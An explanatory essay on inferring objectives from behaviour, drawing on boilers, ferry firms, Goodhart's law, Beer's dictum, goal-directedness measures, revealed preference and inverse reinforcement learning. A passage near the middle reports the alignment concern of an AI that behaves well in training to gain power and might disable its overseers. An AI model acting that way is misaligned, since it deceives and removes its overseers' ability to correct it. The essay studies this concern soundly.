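# Can a system's real objective be read from its behaviour? Proxies, money and power in organisations and AI

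## Stated objectives, proxies and the goals they serve

An objective is the outcome that an agent's choices aim at. People attribute objectives to one another, and to companies, public bodies and AI systems, mostly because it helps them predict what they will do. For example, someone who knows that a supermarket chain puts market share ahead of this year's profit can guess how it will respond when a rival cuts prices.

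"Objective" can mean several things, though. The *stated objective* is a system's purpose as described by the system, its makers or its charter. The *pursued objective* is what its choices in fact aim at, if they aim at anything. Most targets also have an *underlying goal*, the thing of value that the target should serve, and a *proxy*, the measurable quantity that people use in its place. As the philosopher Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, people care about education and measure test scores, care about health and count steps, and care about welfare and measure GDP. Proxies are useful because the goal itself is often too complicated to measure. But because a proxy and its goal usually move together, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which of the two an agent is pursuing.

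### The jammed gauge

An operator keeps a steam boiler's pressure gauge at 50 by damping the fire when the needle rises and adding fuel when it falls. The operator may want the gauge to read 50 because their wages depend on the logged readings. They may want the steam itself to be at 50 because the machines down the line need it. Or they may only want the boiler not to burst, and 50 is comfortably below the danger mark. While the gauge works, all three goals lead to the same actions, so a supervisor could watch for ten years without learning which one the operator has.

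Then the needle jams at 50, and the operator notices.

The operator who wants the needle at 50 does nothing, because the stuck needle will stay there without any work, and doesn't want a mechanic to repair it. The operator who wants the pressure at 50 still has to keep it there, but has lost the only reading. This operator looks for a second gauge, judges the steam by how the machines run, calls the mechanic and keeps the fire going in the meantime. The operator who wants the boiler not to burst doesn't need the pressure to be at 50, and lets the fire die down until somebody has fixed the gauge, because a cold boiler won't burst.

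It matters whether the operator notices that the gauge is stuck. Suppose the needle sticks at 40 and nobody realises. All three operators will shovel in coal to raise the reading, and the boiler may burst, even for the operator who most wanted to prevent that. An agent's actions depend on both its objective and its *world model*, its beliefs about how its actions lead to outcomes, so a burst boiler is poor evidence that anyone wanted it to burst.

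If instead the gauge works but an inspector finds a crack that makes any pressure above 30 dangerous, the operator who fears a burst lowers the pressure to 30, while the other two, if they care about nothing else, keep it at 50. The supervisor learns something about who fears a burst, but still can't tell who cares about the needle and who cares about the pressure.

The principle is that behaviour is evidence between two objectives only where they recommend different actions. A situation of that kind is a *separating case*. In terms of probability, an observer starts with some odds between objective A and objective B, and seeing an action multiplies those odds by

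P(action | A) / P(action | B).

When both objectives lead to the same act, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even ten years of logbooks recording such acts leave the odds unchanged. A case where the objectives lead to different acts shifts the odds but doesn't settle the matter, because real agents can also be lazy or clumsy. Suppose nine in ten operators whose objective is the needle reading would leave a jammed gauge alone, and one in ten whose objective is the pressure itself would do so out of laziness. One neglected gauge then multiplies the odds that the operator's objective is the needle reading by nine.

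Researchers who study artificial agents make the same point using the term *policy*, which means a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation, including situations that never come up. The boiler operator's policy covers the jammed needle even in a plant where no needle has ever jammed.

Researchers use a *reward function* to represent an objective. It is a rule that assigns a number to each step an agent takes. If the agent has to find the door in a maze, the rule might give 1 for reaching the door and 0 for every other step.

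Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined training an agent on that maze reward when every door is red. A reward of 1 for reaching *something red* would fit the whole training record equally well. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects other than doors would distinguish the two rewards.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, navigate a maze drawn in text towards a goal square. In one layout, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first, and it did so in every run. It could have been trying to reach the goal, or it could have been drawn to keys themselves. To separate these explanations, they removed the door and left the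 key, now useless, in the maze. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

This result is less clear than the boiler's. Seventeen per cent is far too low for an agent whose goal is to collect keys, but higher than expected for one that cares only about the goal square. The model might have been partly pursuing keys, or it might sometimes have failed to work out that the key no longer mattered. Arghal and colleagues warn that limited ability can be mistaken for a lack of goal-directedness, which is one of their reasons for also looking inside the model.

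### What a firm might be after

A hypothetical company runs a ferry between an island and the mainland. Its charter commits it to keeping the island connected all year, and it reports a profit every spring.

The charter is weak evidence of what the company pursues. *Goals or Outcome Statements*, a chapter in an OpenStax management textbook, classes the goals stated in charters, annual reports and public statements as official goals, and describes them as usually ambiguous and meant to win acceptance. Reported profit is more concrete, but it is also a proxy and could stand in for at least four things.

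*Money* is a claim on goods, because other people will accept it in exchange for them. *Wealth* is the goods and capacities themselves, such as the ferry company's boats, its pier and a crew that knows the channel. Adam Smith spent much of a chapter in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) distinguishing the two. He thought people confuse them because money is both the instrument of commerce and the measure of value, so getting rich and getting money sound like the same activity. Spaniards landing on an unknown American coast would ask whether there was gold nearby, while the Tartars asked a French king's envoy whether France had plenty of sheep and oxen. Both wanted to know whether the country was rich enough to be worth conquering, but they used different proxies for wealth. Smith judged the Tartars a little nearer the truth, since wealth consists "in what money purchases".

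Smith also saw why a merchant might reasonably seek money. Goods perish, bills must be paid in cash, and a merchant, unlike a nation, can go bankrupt with a full warehouse if he can't find a buyer in time. So a firm that hoards cash may be pursuing wealth and holding the cash as a precaution.

*Resources* are anything an agent can use to bring about an outcome, including money and wealth but also time, information, permits and goodwill. *Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, including ones that other people would rather prevent. Resources often bring power, but a gain in resources can also come with a loss of power. For example, if the ferry company's founder sells most of the voting shares to pay for new boats, the company gains resources and the founder loses power over it.

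In good years, the ferry operator's behaviour doesn't show which objective it is pursuing. Full boats bring profit, cash, a bigger fleet and more influence with the harbour board, and they also serve the islanders, so running more boats advances every candidate objective.

A company's choices distinguish these objectives when it faces trouble or a tempting offer. If the currency is about to lose much of its value, a company that wants money for its own sake keeps its cash, while one that wants wealth buys boats and fuel. If a competitor offers more for the route than it could ever earn, a company that wants money or resources sells, but one that wants to control the only crossing refuses. If the harbour offers a long lease on a pier the company does not currently need, a company that wants profit this year declines, while one that is building up resources signs. On a stormy February morning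 with six passengers, a company that follows its charter sails, and one that wants profit stays in port.

Each of these choices also has an innocent explanation based on the managers' beliefs, as in the example of the unnoticed jam. They might refuse the offer because they expect traffic to treble. This is one reason a single revealing decision is seldom enough to establish what a firm is after.

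### Four meanings of "what it optimises for"

Someone who asks what the ferry company optimises for could be asking what its makers intended, what the process that shaped or selected it rewarded, what the company represents and aims at in its internal plans and meetings, or which objective best predicts its behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues drew the same distinctions for machine learning. Programmers have an intended goal, but training rewards a *base objective*, which may capture that goal badly. The trained model may itself search through possible actions for ones that score well by its own standard, the *mesa-objective* (from the Greek for "below"). The *behavioural objective* is what an observer would infer from the model's behaviour if their inferences were perfect.

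Their simplest illustration is a bottle cap. A designer optimised the cap to keep water in, but the cap itself does not optimise for anything, because nothing in it compares options. It still has a behavioural objective, though only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap. Any object, even a brick, has an objective in this sense, so the fact that some objective fits a system's behaviour tells an observer very little.

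Evolution is the opposite case. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but people who decide not to have children are aiming at something else. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and say it would not hold up under close inspection. Still, it shows that a process can reward one thing and produce an agent that wants another.

All four answers can differ for the ferry company. The founders intended a year-round link for the island. Over thirty years, three companies worked the crossing. Two missed their loan repayments and closed, and this one survived, so selection favoured paying lenders on time. Managers inside the company compare plans by forecast passenger numbers and pick the highest. Yet an outsider who tabulates their decisions finds that the goal "keep every rival off the crossing" predicts them best. This can happen even if nobody in the company cares about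 rivals. If the forecasts wrongly assume that any competitor would take half the traffic, a plan that shuts competitors out will always have the highest forecast.

The best answer depends on what it will be used for. The rule about rivals is the better guide to next year's decision, but it stops working once somebody corrects the forecasts. After that, passenger numbers predict decisions better. Here, "pursued objective" means the internal objective, where there is one. Some writers argue that behaviour is all we need to look at, because a system's purpose is what it does.

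An AI system may want something other than what its training rewarded, which is a practical worry. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes three kinds of motivation that the same training could produce. An AI might want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. It might want to get through training because that will give it power to use later for some other end. Or it might follow a patchwork of habits that happened to score well. All three behave alike in training but differ in deployment, where an AI that wants power has reason to disable its overseers, while one that follows a patchwork of habits probably lacks the competence to do something so novel.

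Whether an AI system has an internal objective is partly an empirical question. People say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm without supposing that it has an inner representation of a warm room, but some philosophers hold that real goals require such representations. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for programming. They required a goal state to exist before the action starts, allow different means in different settings, and last until the action is done.

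Researchers gave a language model lists of small coding tasks and picked out 122 of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They could read the model's next step from those heads in plain English about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% of the time a little later, still three tokens (word fragments) before the step began. When they copied the signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in the new language. The signal seems to be a real internal representation of what to do next, but the prompt had listed the steps, so it encodes a task someone else set and does not show what goals of its own, if any, such a model has.

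### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies began as a remark on monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation set targets for the money supply, which was easier to manage. Each bank chose the measure of money that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

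Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, traces the first reference to the law to his paper on British experience, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

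The popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Her version is easier to remember and also broader, since it covers any measure, whereas Goodhart was describing a correlation that a policymaker had observed and then relied on. Neither version claims that pursuing the measure harms the underlying goal, which is a stronger claim and needs its own conditions.

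Goodhart's law is about measures rather than what anyone wants. But when a proxy stops tracking its goal, the two start to favour different actions, and an observer can see which one a system pursues. That was hard to see while the two favoured the same actions. In the 1970s, central banks had to choose between their monetary targets and the control of inflation that the targets were meant to achieve. Gerald Bouey, who ran Canada's central bank, reportedly quipped that the bank had not walked out on its monetary targets, the targets had walked out on the bank. Someone who wanted the targets only for their effect on inflation would talk that way. Goodhart also noticed the other response. Authorities that have set a target often feel a need to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures by the firms they regulate so that they can claim success. They then treat the target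 much as an operator treats a gauge when he cares about the needle and not what it measures.

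## The case for taking a system's purpose to be what it does

The best-known argument for judging a system by its behaviour comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. He used the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and in many later talks. In a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, published in a journal as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he said the phrase stood for "bald fact" and made a better starting point than "familiar attributions of good intention". He also said there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

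Beer's own examples were everyday complaints. A car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before his garage could mend the old ones. The company may have wanted to tie up as little money as possible in spares, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He also lived in west Wales, forty miles from a main-line station, and had to take a small diesel train that was full of tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the train's purpose was to stop him working or smoking. He knew this might sound absurd, but he took it to show that observers impute purposes to systems. In a line from the same book, reprinted by Quality Digest, he wrote that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions".

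So Beer wasn't claiming to have discovered the car company's secret aim. In *The Viable System Model* (1989) he recalled that nothing in his career had caused more confusion than the question of what a health system was for, because each interested group had its own view. When a manager asks what business "we" are in, shareholders, employees, customers and tax collectors all answer differently. Beer had also learned in military research to treat a system as a black box, because an enemy doesn't reveal the rules it follows.

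The dictum is strongest as advice about where to begin. Someone investigating the ferry company would record its sailings, cancellations and fares before reading its charter, and would treat the charter as one more thing the company produces. This is good advice, but it leaves open which of the things the company does is its purpose.

### Hospitals, armies and buses

In 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticised the dictum, arguing that, taken literally, it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian army is to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital and the army are attempting something difficult and partly failing, and the buses' emissions are a side effect of carrying passengers, but if purpose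 just means outcome, no system can fail at its purpose or have side effects.

Alexander answered his critics in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), whose title uses the dictum's initials. Some had cited Beer's negative version, that there is no point in claiming a system's purpose is to do what it "constantly" fails to do. Alexander's counterexample was Iranian intelligence, which keeps failing to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. An observer who assumes that the agency is trying to stop infiltration will expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, the observer has no more reason to expect these activities than unrelated ones.

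Alexander has the stronger argument, though his example isn't clear-cut. A security service may also suppress dissent at home and give jobs to loyalists, and someone who knew only about its aims regarding Israel would then find much of its behaviour puzzling. That is a reason to attribute several purposes to the service, still including the one it keeps failing to achieve.

Other critics argued that tolerated side effects are informative, because people who know their system causes harm and carry on have at least accepted that harm. Alexander replied by imagining a city department that exists to emit carbon dioxide and has a network of pipes that people sometimes ride motorcycles along. Like the bus system, it produces both transport and fumes, but it clearly has a different purpose. If both were offered cheap electric vehicles, the people running the buses would welcome them and those running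 the department would turn them down.

The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed a test of this kind, based on the Catholic doctrine of double effect: would the system happily switch if it could get the good outcome without the bad one? She thought that a cancer hospital would, and that the American system of environmental review would not. Alexander liked the test but doubted that the question always has an answer for the system as a whole. Suppose a charity pays its chief executive lavishly. The board, the junior staff and the donors might all accept a plan that helped the poor equally well and paid the executive nothing, while the executive would fight it. The charity's current behaviour is a compromise among them.

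In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Aashish Reddy argued that the difficulty of identifying an institution's intention supports the dictum that its purpose is what it does. Reddy considered the search for a single intention hopeless because goals belong to individuals, and an institution's founders, leaders and staff usually have different ones. Many people in a civil service may want rapid change even though it rewards caution at every step, and in Reddy's view its purpose is closer to what those rewards produce. Reddy conceded that the dictum fails for the hospital and the army, where the problem itself is hard, but kept it for cases in which a different structure would produce a different outcome.

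Part of this dispute is about words, since Alexander treats "purpose" and "goal" as synonyms and Reddy doesn't. But Reddy's restriction matters, because nobody can apply it by looking at outcomes alone. To tell whether caution in the civil service resembles deaths in the hospital, an investigator has to know what else the organisation could have done.

One critic argued that a government which talks about affordability while house prices soar must be serving property owners. Alexander listed several other causes, including environmental rules, campaigns against gentrification, and residents who like quiet streets. He then pointed out that homeowners often oppose permission to build more densely, even though it usually raises the value of the land. If they cared mainly about the price of their property, they should support it. Their opposition helps distinguish between the explanations, and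 it counts against the one the critic inferred directly from the outcome.

The dictum is therefore defensible only in a narrower form. If the people in charge know about a bad outcome and reject an affordable alternative, the outcome is evidence about what the organisation pursues. "What it does" has to include its policy, meaning what it would do if circumstances changed. The hospital passes this test. Alexander noted that its managers would adopt a cheap way to raise the cure rate, and that nobody would try to push a doctor back into alcoholism to stop cures from reaching 70%.

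### Goals as good predictions

Alexander defended the ordinary idea of purpose by showing that it helps him make predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had built a theory of mind on the same thought. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can use physics, or can assume that the thing will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. The observer can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this third strategy the *intentional stance*. He held that if an observer can use it to predict a system's behaviour reliably across many situations, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and that there is no deeper fact to look for.

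In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful to an opponent, although nothing in the rival program's code represented such an aim. Sen Sharma and colleagues required a goal to exist as an inner state before the action begins, so they would have to say that the rival program had no such goal.

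Dennett also has an answer to the worry that some objective fits even a brick's behaviour. Attributing a goal has to make prediction possible or much easier, and saying that a brick wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what physics already predicts. As for the boiler operator whose gauge has never jammed, Dennett can say that the pattern includes what the operator would do if it did. There may then be a fact about whether the operator is trying to control the needle or the steam, even though ten years of logbooks don't reveal it. He accepted that two attributions might sometimes fit the whole pattern equally well, and that nothing would then make one of them the true one.

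MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a candidate goal written as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average score that some policy could achieve on U, they find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. These policies make up a family, Q(U), which runs from strenuous pursuit of U through indifference to strenuous avoidance. They then ask which member of the family best predicts the agent's actual policy π, and how much better it does than a guess that every option is equally likely:

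MEG(π, U) = max over q in Q(U) of E[ Σ ( log q(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here a is the action the agent takes, s is what it knows at the time, and n is the number of options it has. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose that the boiler operator has two options, adding fuel or damping the fire, that one of them always brings the steam closer to 50, and that the operator picks the right one 90% of the time. The best predictor in the family also picks the right one 90% of the time, so each decision scores

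0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

An operator who never errs scores 1 bit, and one who tosses a coin scores 0. An operator who is wrong 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, the same as one who is right 90% of the time, because the family of policies used in the measure includes ones that avoid the goal. A high score therefore means that the behaviour is strongly related to the goal, but the observer still has to check whether the operator is pursuing or avoiding it.

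While the gauge works, "needle at 50" and "steam at 50" get the same score for any operator. Once the needle jams, the scores can differ. An operator who judges the steam by the sound of the machines, and still chooses correctly nine times in ten, still scores 0.53 bits for the steam goal but zero for the needle goal, because nothing anyone does to the fire will move the needle. Even an operator who cares only about the needle, and sits down when it jams, scores zero for the needle goal. Sitting and shovelling now serve that goal equally well, so it doesn't predict the sitting. A wish to avoid work does predict it, but an observer who left that wish off the list of candidate goals would miss it.

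A maze experiment shows how the measure might work on a real system. Arghal and colleagues gave their language model a layout with two equally short routes to the goal square, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The goal of reaching the square favours neither route, so on its own it predicts that the model would take each route half the time. If the route counts as one choice between two options, adding a preference for keys improves the prediction by about 0.09 bits out of a possible 1. Describing that preference as slight is much more useful than saying only that the model does or doesn't want keys.

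### Is the measurement objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They find conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, the pair also think behavioural methods falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, under uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

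The boiler example shows why coarse goals cause trouble. Suppose the operator has a damper with ten settings, nine of them safe, and cares only about not bursting the boiler, but always uses setting 5 out of habit. The goal "don't burst" makes nine settings equally good, so the best predictor based on it gives setting 5 a probability of one in nine, against one in ten for a blind guess. The score is log(10/9), about 0.15 bits. The goal "use setting 5" scores log 10, about 3.3 bits. By this measure, the operator is far more directed at using setting 5 than at not bursting the boiler, which is all the operator cares about.

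Dividing each score by the highest score possible for that goal would fix this example, because the operator would then get full marks for safety. But it would also make vague goals too easy to satisfy. If nine settings in ten are safe, someone who picks among the safe ones at random also gets full marks, which shows very little about their goal. A better test is to lock setting 5 and see whether the operator moves to another safe setting. The safety goal predicts this move, while the goal "use setting 5" no longer predicts anything.

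Underspecification is a deeper problem because MacDermott and colleagues' formula can only score a goal that an observer proposes. If any goal is allowed, "do exactly what this system does" will get the highest score for every system that behaves predictably, even a brick. Dennett's comparison with physics would rule out the brick, but the formula compares each goal only with random guessing. The observer therefore has to limit the candidates in advance, for instance to goals about steam pressure, and sets that limit according to their own interests.

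This makes the score relative but not arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals and the situations will compute the same MEG, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference will agree on a car's speed. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection therefore has little force for a bounded question, such as whether an operator serves the needle or the steam. It is much stronger against anyone who hopes to discover an unfamiliar system's goals just by measuring it.

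When an agent is uncertain, an observer who assumes it has the wrong beliefs will infer the wrong goal, as with the unnoticed jam. Limited ability distorts the score in a similar way. Arghal and colleagues describe work by Everitt and colleagues (2025), who try to allow for this by measuring an agent's goal-directedness relative to its abilities. They find that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance.

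When several agents interact, they may have no single goal. Alexander's example is homelessness in San Francisco, where some groups build shelters and others campaign to stop the police forcing people into them. Each group's own aim predicts what it does. An observer who treated them as one system might conclude that its purpose was to preserve homelessness, though none of them is trying to do that. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents. They don't think looking inside a system solves the problem, since someone still has to decide which inner states count as goals.

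### Flies or specks

Philosophers in a rival tradition look for purpose in a system's past. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so only the pumping is a function. In Ruth Millikan's related account from 1984, a trait's function is what its ancestors did that led to them being copied.

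Judging a system's purpose by its history answers both of Alexander's objections. New York has buses because they carry people, and the fumes played no part in bringing them about. Millikan showed with sperm that a thing can also have a purpose it rarely achieves, since the function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg and nearly all of them fail. Beer's negative version of the dictum would deny them that purpose, with no obvious benefit to biology.

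It is hard to say exactly what history selected for. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his co-workers reported that a frog chooses its food by size and movement alone. It will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect, and it will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. The frog's target could be either flies or small, dark, moving specks.

Judging by its behaviour, a frog seems to be after specks rather than flies, because it will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. A defender of the historical account can reply that the frog has made a mistake. Its ancestors survived because snapping got them food, and pellets are not food. Jerry Fodor, a persistent critic of this approach, answered in 1990 that the ancestors' survival can be explained equally well by saying that they snapped at flies or that they snapped at specks. Nearly every small dark moving thing in the ponds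 where frogs evolved was an insect, so the frogs that snapped at flies were the same frogs that snapped at specks.

It would help if only one of the two had made a difference, as in Elliott Sober's example of a toy sieve. Its holes let only the smallest balls through, and those all happen to be green. A large green ball would have stuck, and a small ball of another colour would have passed through, so the sieve selects green balls but selects them *for* being small.

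The frog is a harder case because both properties played a causal role. Darkness and movement triggered the snap, and nourishment kept the frog alive. Ancestral frogs would have starved if the insects had been motionless or if the specks had been grit. Millikan looks at what the rest of the animal needed from the snap and answers "food". Karen Neander looks at what the visual system was responding to and answers "something small, dark and moving". They can agree on all the facts about frogs and still disagree, because they pick out different links in the same causal chain.

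The ferry company's history is ambiguous in the same way. The company outlived two rivals because it paid its lenders. It could pay them because its boats were full, and they were full because islanders needed to cross. Even if markets select firms this way, we can't tell from this history whether the company's function is to pay lenders, fill boats or connect the island.

Language models also have a selection history. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like evolution to satisfy accounts of this kind. But they also note that the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, with no direct pressure to represent what is true. Because the plausible continuation is also the true one in much written text, that stage could have selected for tracking the world or for tracking what people write about it, the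 same ambiguity as with flies and specks. Later training adds other rewards.

Further evidence about frogs wouldn't settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander, since they expect frogs to snap at the same things. They disagree about which facts the word "function" should refer to, which is a matter for argument. Argument also shows that a purpose can't simply be an outcome, and that a score for goal-directedness depends on which goals the observer allowed. But we can't learn by argument whether a particular hospital would adopt a cheap improvement, or whether a frog that had swallowed ten pellets would start to refuse them. Goldstein and Levinstein think it matters a great deal whether a language model's outputs are stable enough for a goal to be their best explanation. They find its behaviour in games suggestive, but the data so far inconclusive. More observations would help, though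 whether even unlimited observations could single out one objective is a question for proof.

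## What can be proved about an objective from behaviour alone

Economists were the first to look for proofs of this kind. They assumed that consumers maximise utility, a number for how much they value what they buy, but nobody could measure utility directly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. Economists call this *revealed preference*.

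Purchases can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a shopper buys only fish and bread. In the first week a fish costs £2 and a loaf £1, and the shopper spends £10 on four fish and two loaves. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper spends £10 on two fish and four loaves. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost £8. So the shopper chose the basket with more fish in the first week and the one with more bread in the second, though each time the other basket would have left £2 to spare. No fixed taste for food explains both choices, at least if the shopper always has a use for another £2.

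Samuelson thought excluding contradictions between two purchases would be enough to recover a utility function. Hendrik Houthakker added that longer loops matter too, such as when a shopper picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat then settled the question for a finite list of purchases, which is all anyone ever has. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) explains that some utility function fits the list if and only if the list contains no loop in which the shopper could have afforded the next basket at every step, with money left over at least once. For any basket, the utility function must give some nearby basket a slightly higher utility. Otherwise, a function that gives every basket the same utility would fit any purchases.

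Afriat's proof builds the function. It assigns each week i a utility level φᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ, roughly the value of an extra pound that week. If the purchases contain no forbidden loop, these numbers can always be chosen so that the following function fits every purchase:

u(x) = the lowest, over all weeks i, of φᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of x at week i's prices − amount spent in week i).

Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into this function, and the shopper example shows why. Suppose the shopper had bought each basket in the other week, choosing more fish when fish was cheap and more bread when bread was cheap. Each week they would have spent £8, and the other basket would have cost £10. They would pass Afriat's test, but only because they never turned down a basket they could have had for the same money. Their choices would fit a utility function that ranks the basket with more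 fish higher, or one that ranks the basket with more bread higher. With five such baskets, all 120 possible rankings would fit.

Passing the test therefore shows that some objective fits the shopper's choices, but not which one. Failing is more informative because it rules out every fixed objective of this kind, though a shopper whose tastes changed between the two weeks would also fail.

### From a policy to a reward

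A purchase is a single decision, but a boiler operator or a ferry company makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what it can do next. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for the reward function behind a given policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

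They described the agent's world as a list of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward is worth 90% as much if it arrives one step later and 81% as much if it arrives two steps later.

In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, Ng and Russell's central result is that a policy π is the best possible for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

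(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for being in each state. Multiplying it by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the total discounted reward the agent will collect starting from each state if it follows the policy. P_π lists where the policy's action leads from each state, and P_a lists where action a leads. So the inequality means the agent could never gain by taking action a once and then going back to its policy.

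An observer who knows the policy and how the world works knows everything in this formula except R, and can solve for it. But R = 0 is always a solution, because it makes both sides zero. An agent that gets no reward whatever it does has no reason to choose one action over another, so any behaviour is optimal for it. Watching it for longer, or in more places, never rules out R = 0. Amin and Singh point out that no cleverer method can fix this. An indifferent agent may happen to behave just like one with a goal, so a method that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents that do have goals.

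Ng and Russell chose, from all the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This sensible rule of thumb rejects the all-zero reward, but nothing in the behaviour itself justifies using this rule over another. Afriat's ban on flat utility functions was also an assumption.

### Cash and goods

The all-zero reward is easy to dismiss because few people seriously suspect that a ferry company has no objective. It is more troubling when two rewards fit the same behaviour and both look like real objectives.

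Suppose an agent can be in three states. It begins at *start*, where it can earn cash. In *cash*, it can buy goods or keep the money. Reaching *goods* ends the run. The reward is 10 for reaching *goods* and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to earn the cash and spend it at once. The 10 arrives on the second step, so the policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from *start*.

Now make a second reward function by adding a term to each step:

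0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ, the *potential*, is a number attached to each state. Let Φ be 9 for cash and 0 for the other two.

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to cash | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 |
| Cash to goods | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = 1 |
| Sitting on cash | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |

The rewards in the second column total 8.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 9 from the start, the same as before. Someone who read them in a program's code might still think the agent mainly wants money, because getting cash earns it 8.1 and turning the cash into goods earns only 1 more. The two rewards also give the same totals for bad plans. An agent that waits one step before buying gets 8.1 under either, and one that never buys gets 0 under either, because the second reward's penalties for holding the money eventually cancel what the agent gained by earning it.

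The added term rewards the agent as soon as it has cash, then takes that reward back when the agent spends the cash, or gradually while the agent holds it. Each plan from the start therefore has the same total reward with or without the added term, so the agent behaves in the same way.

Adding a term of this form is called *potential shaping*, and programmers use it to give a learning agent early hints that it is on the right track. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit Ng and two co-workers with proving in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment. New shops, higher prices or a risk of theft would therefore change both agents' behaviour in the same way, and which of them "really" wants money is arguably only a question about how their objectives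 are written down.

A third agent has money as its objective. It gets 1 for every step that ends with cash in its hands and nothing for goods. While the shop is shut, an observer can't tell it from the other two, because all three earn cash and keep it. The first two do so because they expect the shop to open. When it opens, they buy and the third does not, since buying would end a stream of rewards worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The chance to buy is therefore a separating case for the third agent, but no shop would let an observer tell the first two apart.

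### What more experiments can settle

Amin and Singh named these two sorts of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* cannot be removed by any experiment. It covers the all-zero reward and changes that affect no decision, such as doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. An experimenter can remove it by changing the environment.

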